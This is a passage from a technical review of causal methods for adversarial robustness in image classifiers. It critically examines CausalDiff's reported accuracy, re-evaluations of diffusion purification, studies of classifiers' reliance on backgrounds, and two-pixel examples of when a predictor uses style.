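| Animal and ground | Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 | $3-2\lambda$ |
| Animal | Animal and ground | 2 | 1 | 1 | $2-2\lambda$ |
| Ground | Animal | 2 | 0 | 0 | $2-2\lambda$ |

The objective penalizes a style factor that duplicates the animal and a content factor that omits the animal. But it gives the first and second rows the same score, so it does not keep the ground out of the content factor. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that models of this form are identifiable under mild conditions. Since the objective does not exclude the second row, those conditions would have to do so.

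### Classifying an attacked picture

Training has two phases on CIFAR-10. For 1,440 passes through the data, the encoder and the diffusion model learn only to rebuild pictures, and for another 560 passes they train together with the classifier on the complete loss. In a tenth of the cases the trainer hides the factors from the diffusion model, so that the same network can also denoise pictures without them. At test time, CausalDiff processes a picture in three stages:

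1. Purification changes the pixels in five gradient steps that reduce the denoising error without the factors. Each step adds noise from one of the 50 least noisy levels, because heavier noise would hide the difference between clean and attacked pictures.
2. Causal factor inference begins with the encoder's estimate of the two factors for the purified picture. Ten more gradient steps then adjust the factors so that the diffusion model denoises the picture as well as possible when it receives them.
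3. The classifier predicts the label from the adjusted content factor and ignores the style factor.

The procedure takes about five seconds per picture on a professional graphics card, while an ordinary network of the encoder's size takes about a hundredth of a second.

### The reported robustness

CausalDiff's 86.39% on CIFAR-10 is an average over three attacks. Two are versions of AutoAttack, one that changes each color value by at most 8/255 and one that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5. The third, StAdv, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colors, with a budget of 0.05. The table gives accuracy in percent. RDC, a robust classifier built on a diffusion model, purifies the picture and then picks the class for which the model fits the result best. DiffPure adds noise to the picture to mask the perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes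 the result to an ordinary classifier.

| Method | No attack | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean | StAdv | Average of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with synthetic pictures | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 | 47.20 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 | 86.39 |
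| CausalDiff, purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 | 77.48 |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 | 81.77 |

Zhang and colleagues call these attacks unseen because the defense did not train on them. The average depends heavily on StAdv, which almost completely defeats the adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the only test that matches that network's training, CausalDiff leads by 12 points instead of 39.

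The abstract also calls its headline figures for CIFAR-100 and GTSRB averages, but they are less comparable. On CIFAR-100, 56.25% is the accuracy under a single attack, AutoAttack at 8/255. CausalDiff scores 65.62% on unattacked CIFAR-100 pictures, about 15 points below RDC. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, 82.62% is the average of 80.86% under each version of AutoAttack and 86.13% in artificial fog, which is not an adversarial attack. The paper's introduction gives 81.79% for the same average.

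The tests used 512 randomly chosen images. The appendix gives this sample size only in its description of GTSRB, but the CIFAR-10 percentages are consistent with it (83.01% is 425 out of 512). With so few images, chance alone can move a figure by about three points in either direction. CausalDiff's seven-point lead over RDC under AutoAttack at 8/255 is larger than that, but its lead on CIFAR-100 is only 3.13 points, or 16 images, and could well be due to chance.

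The comparison with CausalAdv is not very reliable. The CausalDiff paper reports accuracies of 8.76% and 24.36% under AutoAttack for CausalAdv's two versions, while the CausalAdv paper reports 54.09% and 51.56%. Ness and colleagues also found CausalAdv fairly robust, so the CausalDiff paper's tests of it were probably flawed.

### How much the diffusion model does alone

Without the first two stages, the encoder classifies 91.99% of unattacked pictures correctly, but 0.00% under both versions of AutoAttack. Training on the causal objective therefore gives no robustness by itself, and the perturbation passes into the estimated content. All of CausalDiff's robustness comes from the two stages of optimization at test time, which the diffusion model drives.

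Purification followed by an ordinary classifier reaches 74.61% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, although it does not distinguish content from style. An earlier version of this purification, which draws its noise from all levels, reaches 53.32% with the same type of diffusion model. Restricting the noise to the 50 lowest levels thus adds 21 points, far more than the 8.4 points that causal factor inference adds to purification.

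Causal factor inference does help on unattacked pictures, raising accuracy from 83.20% to 90.23%. Purification destroys some of the detail that an ordinary classifier needs, and CausalDiff recovers much of it. It is unclear whether this recovery depends on separating content from style. When Zhang and colleagues removed the overlap penalty from the loss and tested without purification, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 69.14% to 65.04%. The difference is 21 pictures out of 512, which may be real but is not far beyond chance. A much larger weight on the penalty makes the diffusion model collapse, so they could not test whether stronger separation would help more.

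Their experiment on artificial data better isolates the effect of separating the factors. They generated 2,000 samples from eight content and eight style variables, mixed the variables with a random matrix to obtain $x$, and set the label from a weighted sum of the content variables. Under PGD with a budget of 6.4 per coordinate, a model with separate factors kept 71.8% accuracy, while one that used a single factor for both $x$ and the label kept 61.4%. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to zero at a budget of 1.2.

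However, a budget of 6.4 is very large for this data. Each content variable has a standard deviation of 1. If the entries of the random matrix are also about 1 in size, an attacker with this budget can replace the content of a typical sample with content from the other class. A classifier that identified the content correctly would then output the other label, which would be counted as an error. Accuracy above 70% at this budget suggests that PGD failed to find the damaging perturbations, so the experiment is weak evidence for the separation.

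### Whether the factors fit their names

Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the learned content and style factors match their names. The first is a t-SNE plot, which arranges long lists of numbers in two dimensions so that similar lists lie close together. For 5,000 correctly classified test pictures, the content factors form a cluster for each class, with blurred boundaries between dogs, cats and birds. The style factors do not group by class.

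The content clusters are unsurprising, since the loss trains the content factor to predict the label and the plot leaves out misclassified pictures. The lack of clusters in the style factor is more informative, because it suggests that little information about the label leaked into that factor. A classifier trained to predict the label from the style factor would measure this leakage more reliably than a plot.

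The second kind of evidence consists of pictures that the diffusion model generates from one factor at a time. Given a photograph of a brown horse's head, the content factor yields a general picture of a horse, while the style factor keeps specific details such as the color. This is what the causal model predicts, and the same separation appears in the examples that start from attacked pictures. But there are only a few examples, and the pictures can't show whether the content factor also contains a typical background, as in the second row of the table of bits.

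A direct test of whether the factors play their causal roles would combine the content factor of one picture with the style factor of another and ask people to label the result. If the factors do play those roles, people's labels should always match the picture that supplied the content factor. The reconstruction test that Ness and colleagues applied to CausalAdv would also be useful.

### Re-evaluations of diffusion-based defenses

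No outside group appears to have re-evaluated CausalDiff. Its developers adapted the attack to the defense by giving AutoAttack gradients through purification, factor inference and classification, so the attacker knew the whole procedure. They also ran a second attack that combines two older techniques. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) computes gradients as if purification left the image unchanged, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients over several random runs of the defense, 20 in this case. CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy under this second attack.

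Both tests have known weaknesses against diffusion models. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported that AutoAttack fails against diffusion-based purification because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA works against simple filters because they barely change a picture, but diffusion models change even clean pictures considerably, so BPDA's gradients point in the wrong direction. The stronger test is PGD with exact gradients averaged over random runs. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps with 20 runs per step.

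DiffPure is the clearest example of how much the choice of test matters. Its developers reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using approximate gradients, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest. The table compares tests at 8/255, though they used different samples and some used different networks.

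| Test | DiffPure | CausalDiff |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over 20 runs | 81.40 | 88.48 |
| AutoAttack, as run by Zhang and colleagues | 53.12 | 83.01 |
| Exact gradients, averaged over 20 runs (Du and colleagues) | 42.75 to 45.69 | not tested |

CausalDiff uses DDPM, an older and simpler type of diffusion model than the one in DiffPure. Du and colleagues found that a purifier based on DDPM had 35% to 40% accuracy, compared with 65% to 68% under an earlier attack run in the same conditions.

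An attacker can also exploit a random defense by submitting the same picture repeatedly in the hope that one run misclassifies it. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a picture as safe only if all of several runs classify it correctly. It tests likelihood maximization, the purification method that CausalDiff adapts for its first stage. The method's average accuracy fell from 87.77% without an attack to 40.55% under PGD at 4/255, half the usual budget. The share of pictures that every run classified correctly fell from 74.61% to 20.90%.

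Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *DiffBreak* using corrected gradients. When they also accounted for repeated attempts, the robustness of diffusion-based purification fell below 17.19%. They attribute the failure to the diffusion model itself being a neural network. An attacker who follows the gradients through it can steer what it generates, so the purified picture need not be natural. Their argument also applies to CausalDiff's factor inference, which relies on the same kind of network to identify a good explanation of the picture.

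They also designed perturbations that change neighboring pixels together and have no fixed pixel budget. *TARO* (2026) tested this attack on 64 images. Two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0%, while two newer ones, which run an optimization at test time, scored substantially higher. The sample is small, but the results vary too much between purifiers to infer CausalDiff's true robustness from DiffPure's.

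Zhang and colleagues gave AutoAttack gradients through the whole pipeline, which avoided one of the errors that later work identified. But they describe averaging over random runs only for BPDA, whose gradients are approximate, so neither test combined exact gradients with averaging. Computing time may be one reason. At five seconds per run, 200 steps with 20 runs each would take about five and a half hours per picture, not counting the gradients, although running copies in parallel would shorten this. Until someone runs such a test, 83.01% is only an upper limit on CausalDiff's accuracy on those 512 pictures at 8/255.

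## Experiments on perturbation robustness and reliance on style

The CausalAdv, CausalIB and CausalDiff papers evaluate their methods mainly by accuracy under attack, which leaves open whether the classifiers stopped relying on style. If reliance on style is what makes classifiers vulnerable, as Zhang and colleagues claim in the CausalAdv paper, adversarially trained classifiers should rely on style less than ordinary ones, and classifiers that rely on it less should be harder to attack. Several other studies bear on these predictions. Most use the background as the style variable, because researchers can replace it without changing the object.

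### Adversarially trained classifiers and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared 20 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with ordinary ones, all trained on ImageNet. Half of the adversarial ones used a Euclidean budget, which limits the length of the whole perturbation, and half used a per-value budget, which limits the change to each color value. Each kind of budget came in five sizes.

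Two of the tests use objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, so the style is known exactly. ImageNet-9 sorts pictures into nine broad classes and has one test set with backgrounds from the same class and another with random backgrounds. Waterbirds combines photographs of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of training images but only half of test images. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. They then measured how much accuracy each network lost when the background no longer matched the object. The table counts the adversarially trained networks that lost more than the ordinary network of the same architecture.

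| Test | Euclidean budget | Per-value budget |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the most extreme case cited, a ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Two further tests used photographs with their original backgrounds. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. They showed no such extra loss on ImageNet pictures with added noise or blur, which preserve the link between object and background. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and object rotation, so background is not the only possible explanation for the extra loss.

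Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or the rest of the picture and measured which harmed performance more. Larger Euclidean budgets made the networks relatively less sensitive to the object on both RIVAL10, which has ten classes, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. Larger per-value budgets did so only on RIVAL10.

For Euclidean budgets, these results contradict the prediction that adversarial training reduces reliance on style. The evidence is mixed for per-value budgets, which CausalAdv mostly uses. About half of the networks relied on backgrounds more than the ordinary network they were compared with, although the prediction was that nearly all would rely on them less. The counts are also less reliable than they look, because all ten networks in a column are compared with only two ordinary ones.

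### Why a background can survive adversarial training

Suppose a picture consists of two numbers. The first describes a detail of the animal's head and is 0.52 for every cow and 0.48 for every dog. The second is the greenness of the ground, which is 0.8 for grass and 0.2 for sand. Nine in ten cows stand on grass, and nine in ten dogs stand on sand. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift each number by about 0.03, which is too little to turn grass into sand.

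Like the texture classifier in the CausalAdv example, a classifier that uses the detail is always right without an attack and always wrong under attack. A classifier that uses the ground is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. Adversarial training therefore favors the second classifier, although the detail is content and the ground is style. If the animals then swap places, so that nine cows in ten stand on sand, its accuracy drops to 10%.

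Moayeri and colleagues analyze the effect of the budget in a linear regression, where the label $Y$ depends only on the content features and the style features are merely correlated with them. All variables are Gaussian. With weights $\theta$, the attacker can increase the size of the error by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget. For a Euclidean budget, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for a per-value budget it is the sum of their absolute values. The average absolute value of a Gaussian error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, so squaring the worst error and averaging gives

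$$\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

Without an attack, only $\sigma_\theta^2$ remains. Under attack, a classifier may accept a larger ordinary error in exchange for a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$.

Suppose the content feature equals the label and has variance 1, and the style feature has the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 with the label. The table gives the expected squared error for a budget of 1. In the last row, the style feature is ten times larger, so a tenth of the weight has the same effect on the prediction.

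| Weights (content, style) | No attack | Euclidean budget | Per-value budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.05), style ten times larger | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Under a Euclidean budget, spreading the weight over style helps because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between two features. Under a per-value budget, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so using a small style feature only adds error. Once the style feature is large compared with the budget, using it helps under either type of budget.

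In simulations with two content and three style features, Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern. Larger Euclidean budgets shifted more weight onto style, while per-value budgets did so only when the style features had a larger scale. They suspect that scale also explains the difference between RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M. With a thousand classes, some other class is likely to have a very similar background, and a small perturbation may be enough to imitate that background.

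### A style cue that made attacks harder

The same group also tested how a useful style cue affects classifiers' robustness. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with a slight tint, red for most images in five of the classes and green for most images in the other five. They varied how reliably the tint matched the class, and attacked the networks on test images with the same link between tint and class. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint was more reliable. The gap in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was as much as four times larger under attack than on unattacked images.

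This contradicts the prediction that classifiers relying less on style resist perturbations better. The experimenters knew the tint was style because they had added it themselves. The tint probably helps because an attacker must overcome it to reach half of the wrong labels. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived and acknowledge that the style features that helped here may differ from those that earlier work blamed for vulnerability.

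The experiment also shows that standard robustness tests can reward reliance on style. Test images normally have the same link between style and label as the training images, so a classifier can improve its score by using style features that the attacker cannot change within the perturbation budget. Being fragile and being style are separate properties of a feature, so CausalAdv's explanation works only to the extent that fragile features are mostly style.

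### Conditions under which reliance on style falls

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examined smaller perturbation budgets and found cases in which the perturbations reduce reliance on style. Their synthetic data have two features, content and style. The mean of the content feature always has the same sign as the label, while the style feature agrees with the label only for a share $\zeta$ of the examples. Each feature is Gaussian, and the distance between its two clusters determines its separability, meaning how easy the feature is to use.

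Adversarial training is hard to analyze because the attack changes as the classifier learns. Wang and colleagues therefore fit a linear classifier to clean data, perturb every example once against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They test both classifiers on balanced data, in which style no longer predicts the label. If the second classifier is more accurate, it relies less on style.

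With a per-value budget, accuracy on balanced data rose over a broad range of separabilities when the link between style and label was moderate. When the link was strong, accuracy rose only if the content feature was easier to separate than the style feature, and otherwise fell. Euclidean budgets produced no consistent gain. The pattern held in simulations, including some with standard adversarial training.

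A calculation with a least-squares classifier suggests why. If both features have variance 1 within each cluster, the classifier weights each feature in proportion to its signal, meaning its average value in the direction of the label. A per-value attack reduces both signals by the same amount, so the smaller signal shrinks by a larger fraction. The style feature's signal is its cluster mean times $2\zeta-1$, because the examples in which style and label disagree cancel part of it. The table shows the effect of an attack budget of 0.1.

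| Content mean | Style mean | Style agrees with label | Content signal | Style signal | Reliance on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.1 | Falls |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.8 | Falls slightly |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 1.0 to 0.9 | 1.8 to 1.7 | Rises |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 2.0 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 0.8 | Falls |

A Euclidean attack mostly changes the features with the largest weights. In the same calculation, the content feature always loses the larger share of its signal under this attack, which fits the lack of a gain for Euclidean budgets.

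This study supports the prediction that perturbations can reduce reliance on style, but only under certain conditions and only for linear classifiers on synthetic data. Its main calculations use a budget of 0.01 with cluster means between 0.5 and 3, so the perturbations are at most 2% of a mean. Wang and colleagues did not measure accuracy under attack, so the study doesn't test whether a classifier that relies less on style is harder to fool. They also say that separability is hard to quantify in real data, so we do not know where photographs fall in the table. A background like those in Waterbirds, which matches the bird 95% of the time, could easily belong in the third row.

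### Training on plausible counterfactuals

Ilyas and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn to recognize ordinary pictures from adversarial perturbations alone, but not whether those perturbations contained content or style. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the experiment on data with known backgrounds. They also replaced the perturbations with plausible counterfactuals, which are small changes that give a picture a new label while keeping it similar to real pictures of that class. For a picture $x$ and target label $\tilde y$, the method looks for the picture $x'$ that minimizes

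$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\gamma L(x',\tilde y)-\tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\|x'-x\|_0$$

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, and the second makes an existing classifier assign the target label. The third rewards a high estimated density $\hat q$ among pictures of the target class. The last counts the changed values, which favors changing few of them. Unlike the counterfactuals in CADE, these don't come from a causal model.

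Sadiku and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on the altered pictures with their target labels and tested them on unaltered ones. The table gives percentages for Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst. The rarest combination, water birds on land, has only 56 training pictures.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
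|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 87.56 | 64.97 |
| PGD, Euclidean budget | 86.08 | 56.58 |
| PGD, per-value budget | 86.02 | 61.72 |
| Counterfactuals without the plausibility term | 88.58 | 63.04 |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.54 | 76.05 |

Compared with ordinary training, training on plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points and lowered overall accuracy by one point. The network evidently relied less on backgrounds. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the method differs from PGD in that it includes a plausibility term and is designed to change few values. On SpuCoAnimals, where big dogs mostly appear outdoors and small dogs indoors, Sadiku and colleagues report an advantage over the other perturbations but do not claim one over ordinary training.

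Sadiku and colleagues chose the target labels for the PGD pictures at random, so that the original background would not predict the training label. Yet the networks trained on these pictures did worse on the rarest combinations than the ordinary network did, by 8 points for the Euclidean budget and 3 for the per-value budget. This is some evidence that the perturbations carried information about backgrounds, as CausalAdv's explanation would suggest. However, the 3-point difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, and the perturbations may have carried information about the birds as well.

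The main results include no attack on any of these networks, so they do not test the prediction that a classifier that relies less on style is harder to fool. The network trained on plausible counterfactuals would have been a good test, since its reliance on backgrounds had measurably fallen.

### Suppressing the background during adversarial training

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy under attack. Their method, HICAT, combines adversarial training with an attempt to reduce harmful reliance on the background. It builds on earlier methods that also train on inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make the classifier more confident in the correct label. Luo and colleagues found that these perturbations shift the classifier's attention from the object to the background.

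Nobody had labeled the backgrounds, so HICAT has to infer them. A separate network produces a heatmap of the regions that most influence its own output, and HICAT treats the rest of the picture as background. It then corrects the classifier's scores for the inverse example in two steps:

1. The classifier scores the background by itself.
2. HICAT subtracts a fraction $w$ of these background scores from the scores of the whole picture.

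Training pulls the scores of the attacked picture toward the corrected ones. An additional loss term discourages scores that resemble the background scores.

The fraction $w$ is supposed to be small where the background helps and large where it misleads. To set it, Luo and colleagues compare the probability of the correct class for the whole picture with its probability for the background alone, with noise covering the object. If the whole picture has the higher probability, they count the background as helpful or neutral, and $w$ is close to 0. This rule does not work as intended, because it can give a misleading background a small $w$. Suppose a cow stands on sand, and the probability of "cow" is 0.60 for the whole picture and 0.01 for the sand alone. The sand is misleading, but HICAT counts it as helpful or neutral and subtracts almost nothing.

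The method nevertheless improved robustness a little. On CIFAR-10, with a wide 28-layer network, it reached 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 53.10% for DHAT, their earlier method, which always subtracts the background scores in full. Accuracy on unattacked images rose from 83.95% to 85.92%. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.70% to 42.85%. In a test with ResNet-18, HICAT's additions together raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.21% to 50.25%.

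The most relevant result came when Luo and colleagues replaced the heatmaps they used to infer backgrounds with masks from SAM, which outlines objects much more precisely. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.56% to 56.10%. More precise outlines should matter little if the method worked only as general regularization, so this supports the prediction that handling style better makes a classifier harder to attack. A test with deliberately wrong masks would have made the evidence stronger.

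Luo and colleagues did not measure whether the finished classifier relied less on backgrounds. They offer only heatmaps and confidence scores for selected pictures, such as a sewing machine on which HICAT focuses more closely than ordinary adversarial training does. Worst-group accuracy or the ImageNet-9 test would have shown whether robustness and reliance on style changed together.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

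If adversarial training made classifiers rely on content, their answers should resemble people's, at least on pictures that people find easy to classify. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Their accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

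They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, to find pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed, for example where one predicted a lion and the other a race car. The search covered eight classes and all six pairs of classifiers and produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then each chose between the two predicted classes for 168 pictures, giving ten answers per picture.

Each classifier matched participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The low figures are partly a result of the design. The two classifiers targeted by each picture give opposite answers, so whenever one agrees with a participant, the other does not, and the average over the four classifiers has to be 50%. The experiment could have shown that one classifier was closer to people than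 the others, but it did not.

The pictures made to target other classifiers are more informative, because the way they were made does not guarantee the result. On these, the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to generate the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these 17 did not agree with people significantly more often, though all of them were already among the most robust available.

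Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only within a small distance of natural pictures, and their generated pictures can lie far outside it. This is compatible with robust classifiers relying on backgrounds, but the study defines no style variable, and the generator produces object and background together, so a wrong answer could come from either. The comparison also includes no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer to people or further from them. They describe an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that did compare both kinds, in which people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network.

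## How confounding and lost information decide whether a classifier uses style

The experiments on backgrounds show that many classifiers use style, even after adversarial training, but they don't explain why. Some of the causal models make style independent of content, and others let the two be correlated. An example with two pixels shows that whether a classifier uses style depends both on this correlation and on whether the image preserves the content.

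### Four versions of a two-pixel image

Suppose each picture shows one cow from a herd. The content $C$ is how pale its coat is, and the style $S$ is how bright the light is. Both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A program estimates $C$ from two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and we choose the weights that minimize the average squared error. All variables in these examples are jointly normal, so no nonlinear predictor could do better.

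The table shows four versions of the image, where $N$ is random noise with variance 1. The last two columns show how far the prediction moves when the light changes by $\delta$, and how far an attacker can move it by changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$.

| Version | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Correlation of C and S | Best weights | Squared error | Style shift δ | Pixel attack ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
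| Separate pixels | C | S | any except ±1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | ε |
| Mixed pixels | C + S | S | 0 | 1, -1 | 0 | 0 | 2ε |
| Noisy mixed pixels | C + S | S + N | 0 | 2/3, -1/3 | 0.33 | δ/3 | ε |
| Noisy confounded pixels | C + N | S | 0.9 | 0.16, 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76δ | 0.92ε |

With separate pixels, there is no reason to use the light, even at a correlation of 0.9. The light alone would predict the coat with an error of only 0.19, but the first pixel already predicts it with no error. The exception is a correlation of exactly 1 or -1, where the two pixels carry the same information in every training picture and the data don't determine which of them to use.

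With mixed pixels, the light brightens both pixels equally and the second pixel records only the light, so subtracting it from the first leaves exactly the coat. An attacker can still raise the first pixel by $\epsilon$ and lower the second by $\epsilon$, which moves the prediction by $2\epsilon$. The effect is larger if the coat is faint. If the first pixel is $0.05C+S$, the best weights are 20 and -20, and changing each pixel by 0.01 in opposite directions moves the prediction by 0.4. This predictor is easy to attack even though it doesn't respond to the light.

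Noise in the second pixel makes the subtraction unreliable. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives $2w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_1+2w_2=0$, so the weights are 2/3 and -1/3. The light no longer cancels out, so the program predicts a paler coat when the light is brighter. The best predictor that ignores the light has weights 1/2 and -1/2 and an error of 0.50 instead of 0.33. It is better only when the light shifts by more than about 1.2 standard deviations. Content and style are independent here, so the program uses style even without confounding. An attack on the pixels moves the prediction only half as far as it did without the noise. Sensitivity to style can therefore rise while sensitivity to pixel changes falls.

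In the noisy confounded version, the first pixel is a poor measurement of the coat and the light is a good clue to it, perhaps because pale cattle live in sunnier places. The best predictor relies mostly on the light. Its error is 0.16, compared with 0.50 for the best predictor that uses only the first pixel. If the correlation between coat and light reverses to -0.9, the error of the predictor that uses the light rises to 2.45, while the first-pixel predictor's stays at 0.50. Always guessing the average coat would give an error of 1. The predictor that uses the light has the lower error as long as the correlation stays above about 0.63.

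The next table varies the noise in this version. "Content only" is the best predictor that uses just the first pixel.

| Noise variance | Weights (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Error at correlation 0.9 | Error at correlation -0.9 | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.66, 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.16, 0.76 | 0.16 | 2.45 | 0.50 |

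At a noise variance of 0.1, using the light reduces the error by only 0.02, but a reversal multiplies the error by almost seven. When the content is nearly recoverable, using style improves prediction only slightly, but a strong correlation can still make the best predictor depend heavily on style.

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved a similar result about people. A student's knowledge determines an exam score, but the predictor sees only a noisy measure of that knowledge and the student's group. Even with unlimited data, more noise makes the best linear predictor rely more on the group, so it treats equally knowledgeable students differently depending on their group. Without noise, the best predictor doesn't depend on how knowledge is distributed.

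### What it means to use style

In the mixed version, the second pixel contains only style, but its weight is as large as the first pixel's. Someone who read the weights as a measure of importance would conclude that the predictor relies on style. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor variable, because it has no information about the target by itself but helps to remove a disturbance from another variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this pair of pixels to show how misleading weights can be. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives a general formula for the suppressor's weight in a two-class problem, and for the noisy mixed pixels it gives the same ratio of -1/2 as the table.

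*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example. The normal level of a disease marker may differ between men and women even if the disease is equally common in both. A doctor who knows the patient's sex can correct for this difference, although sex alone does not help predict the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a model whose output is statistically independent of a variable that it gives a large weight, and asks what "using a feature" could mean in that case.

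The causal model suggests that a classifier uses style if its output changes when someone intervenes on the style but not the content. By this standard, the predictor for mixed pixels doesn't use the light, but the one for noisy mixed pixels does. Swapping the background behind an object, as in the Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 tests, is this kind of intervention. A heatmap of important pixels involves no such intervention, and it could mark the gray card as a reason for the prediction.

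### When the image reveals its content

The two versions without noise illustrate a general result. It needs two assumptions. The content must be recoverable, meaning that some function $h$ computes it exactly from the image, so $C=h(X)$. The label must also depend only on the content and on noise that has nothing to do with the image, so $Y:=a(C,U_Y)$ with $U_Y$ independent of $C$, $S$ and $U_X$. For any image $x$ and style $s$ that can occur together,

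$$P(Y\mid X=x,S=s)=P\big(a(h(x),U_Y)\mid X=x,S=s\big)=P\big(a(h(x),U_Y)\big)=P(Y\mid X=x)$$

The first step replaces the content with $h(x)$. The second holds because $C$, $S$ and $U_X$ determine the image, so neither the image nor the style carries information about $U_Y$. The last holds by the same argument without conditioning on $S$. Label and style are therefore independent given the image, so knowing the style can't improve a classifier that makes the best use of the image.

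The proof doesn't use the correlation between content and style, so the result holds under any confounding. If the correlation changes while $h$ still recovers the content, $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, so the same classifier remains best. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, state this for labels fully determined by a stable feature, such as the bird's body in Waterbirds. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such features fully informative. They note that a blurred object can violate this condition, because people may then use the background to label it.

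But an image can lose content without making style useful. If we set the correlation to 0 in the noisy confounded version, the best weights are 0.5 for content and 0 for style. Style helps only if it is correlated with the content or disturbs the pixels that show the content.

If the content is recoverable, the best classifier does not need style, so a classifier that uses style must do so for another reason. The training data may be too limited to identify the best classifier, or training may produce a different one.

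### Training data that leave the choice open

Suppose the light is the same in every training picture of the mixed version, so that $S$ is always 0. The weights 1 and 0 then fit the data as well as 1 and -1 do. A program that picks the smaller weights will choose 1 and 0, so changing the light by $\delta$ later will change its prediction by $\delta$. The weights 1 and -1 would still have recovered the content, but the program could not learn this from pictures that all had the same light.

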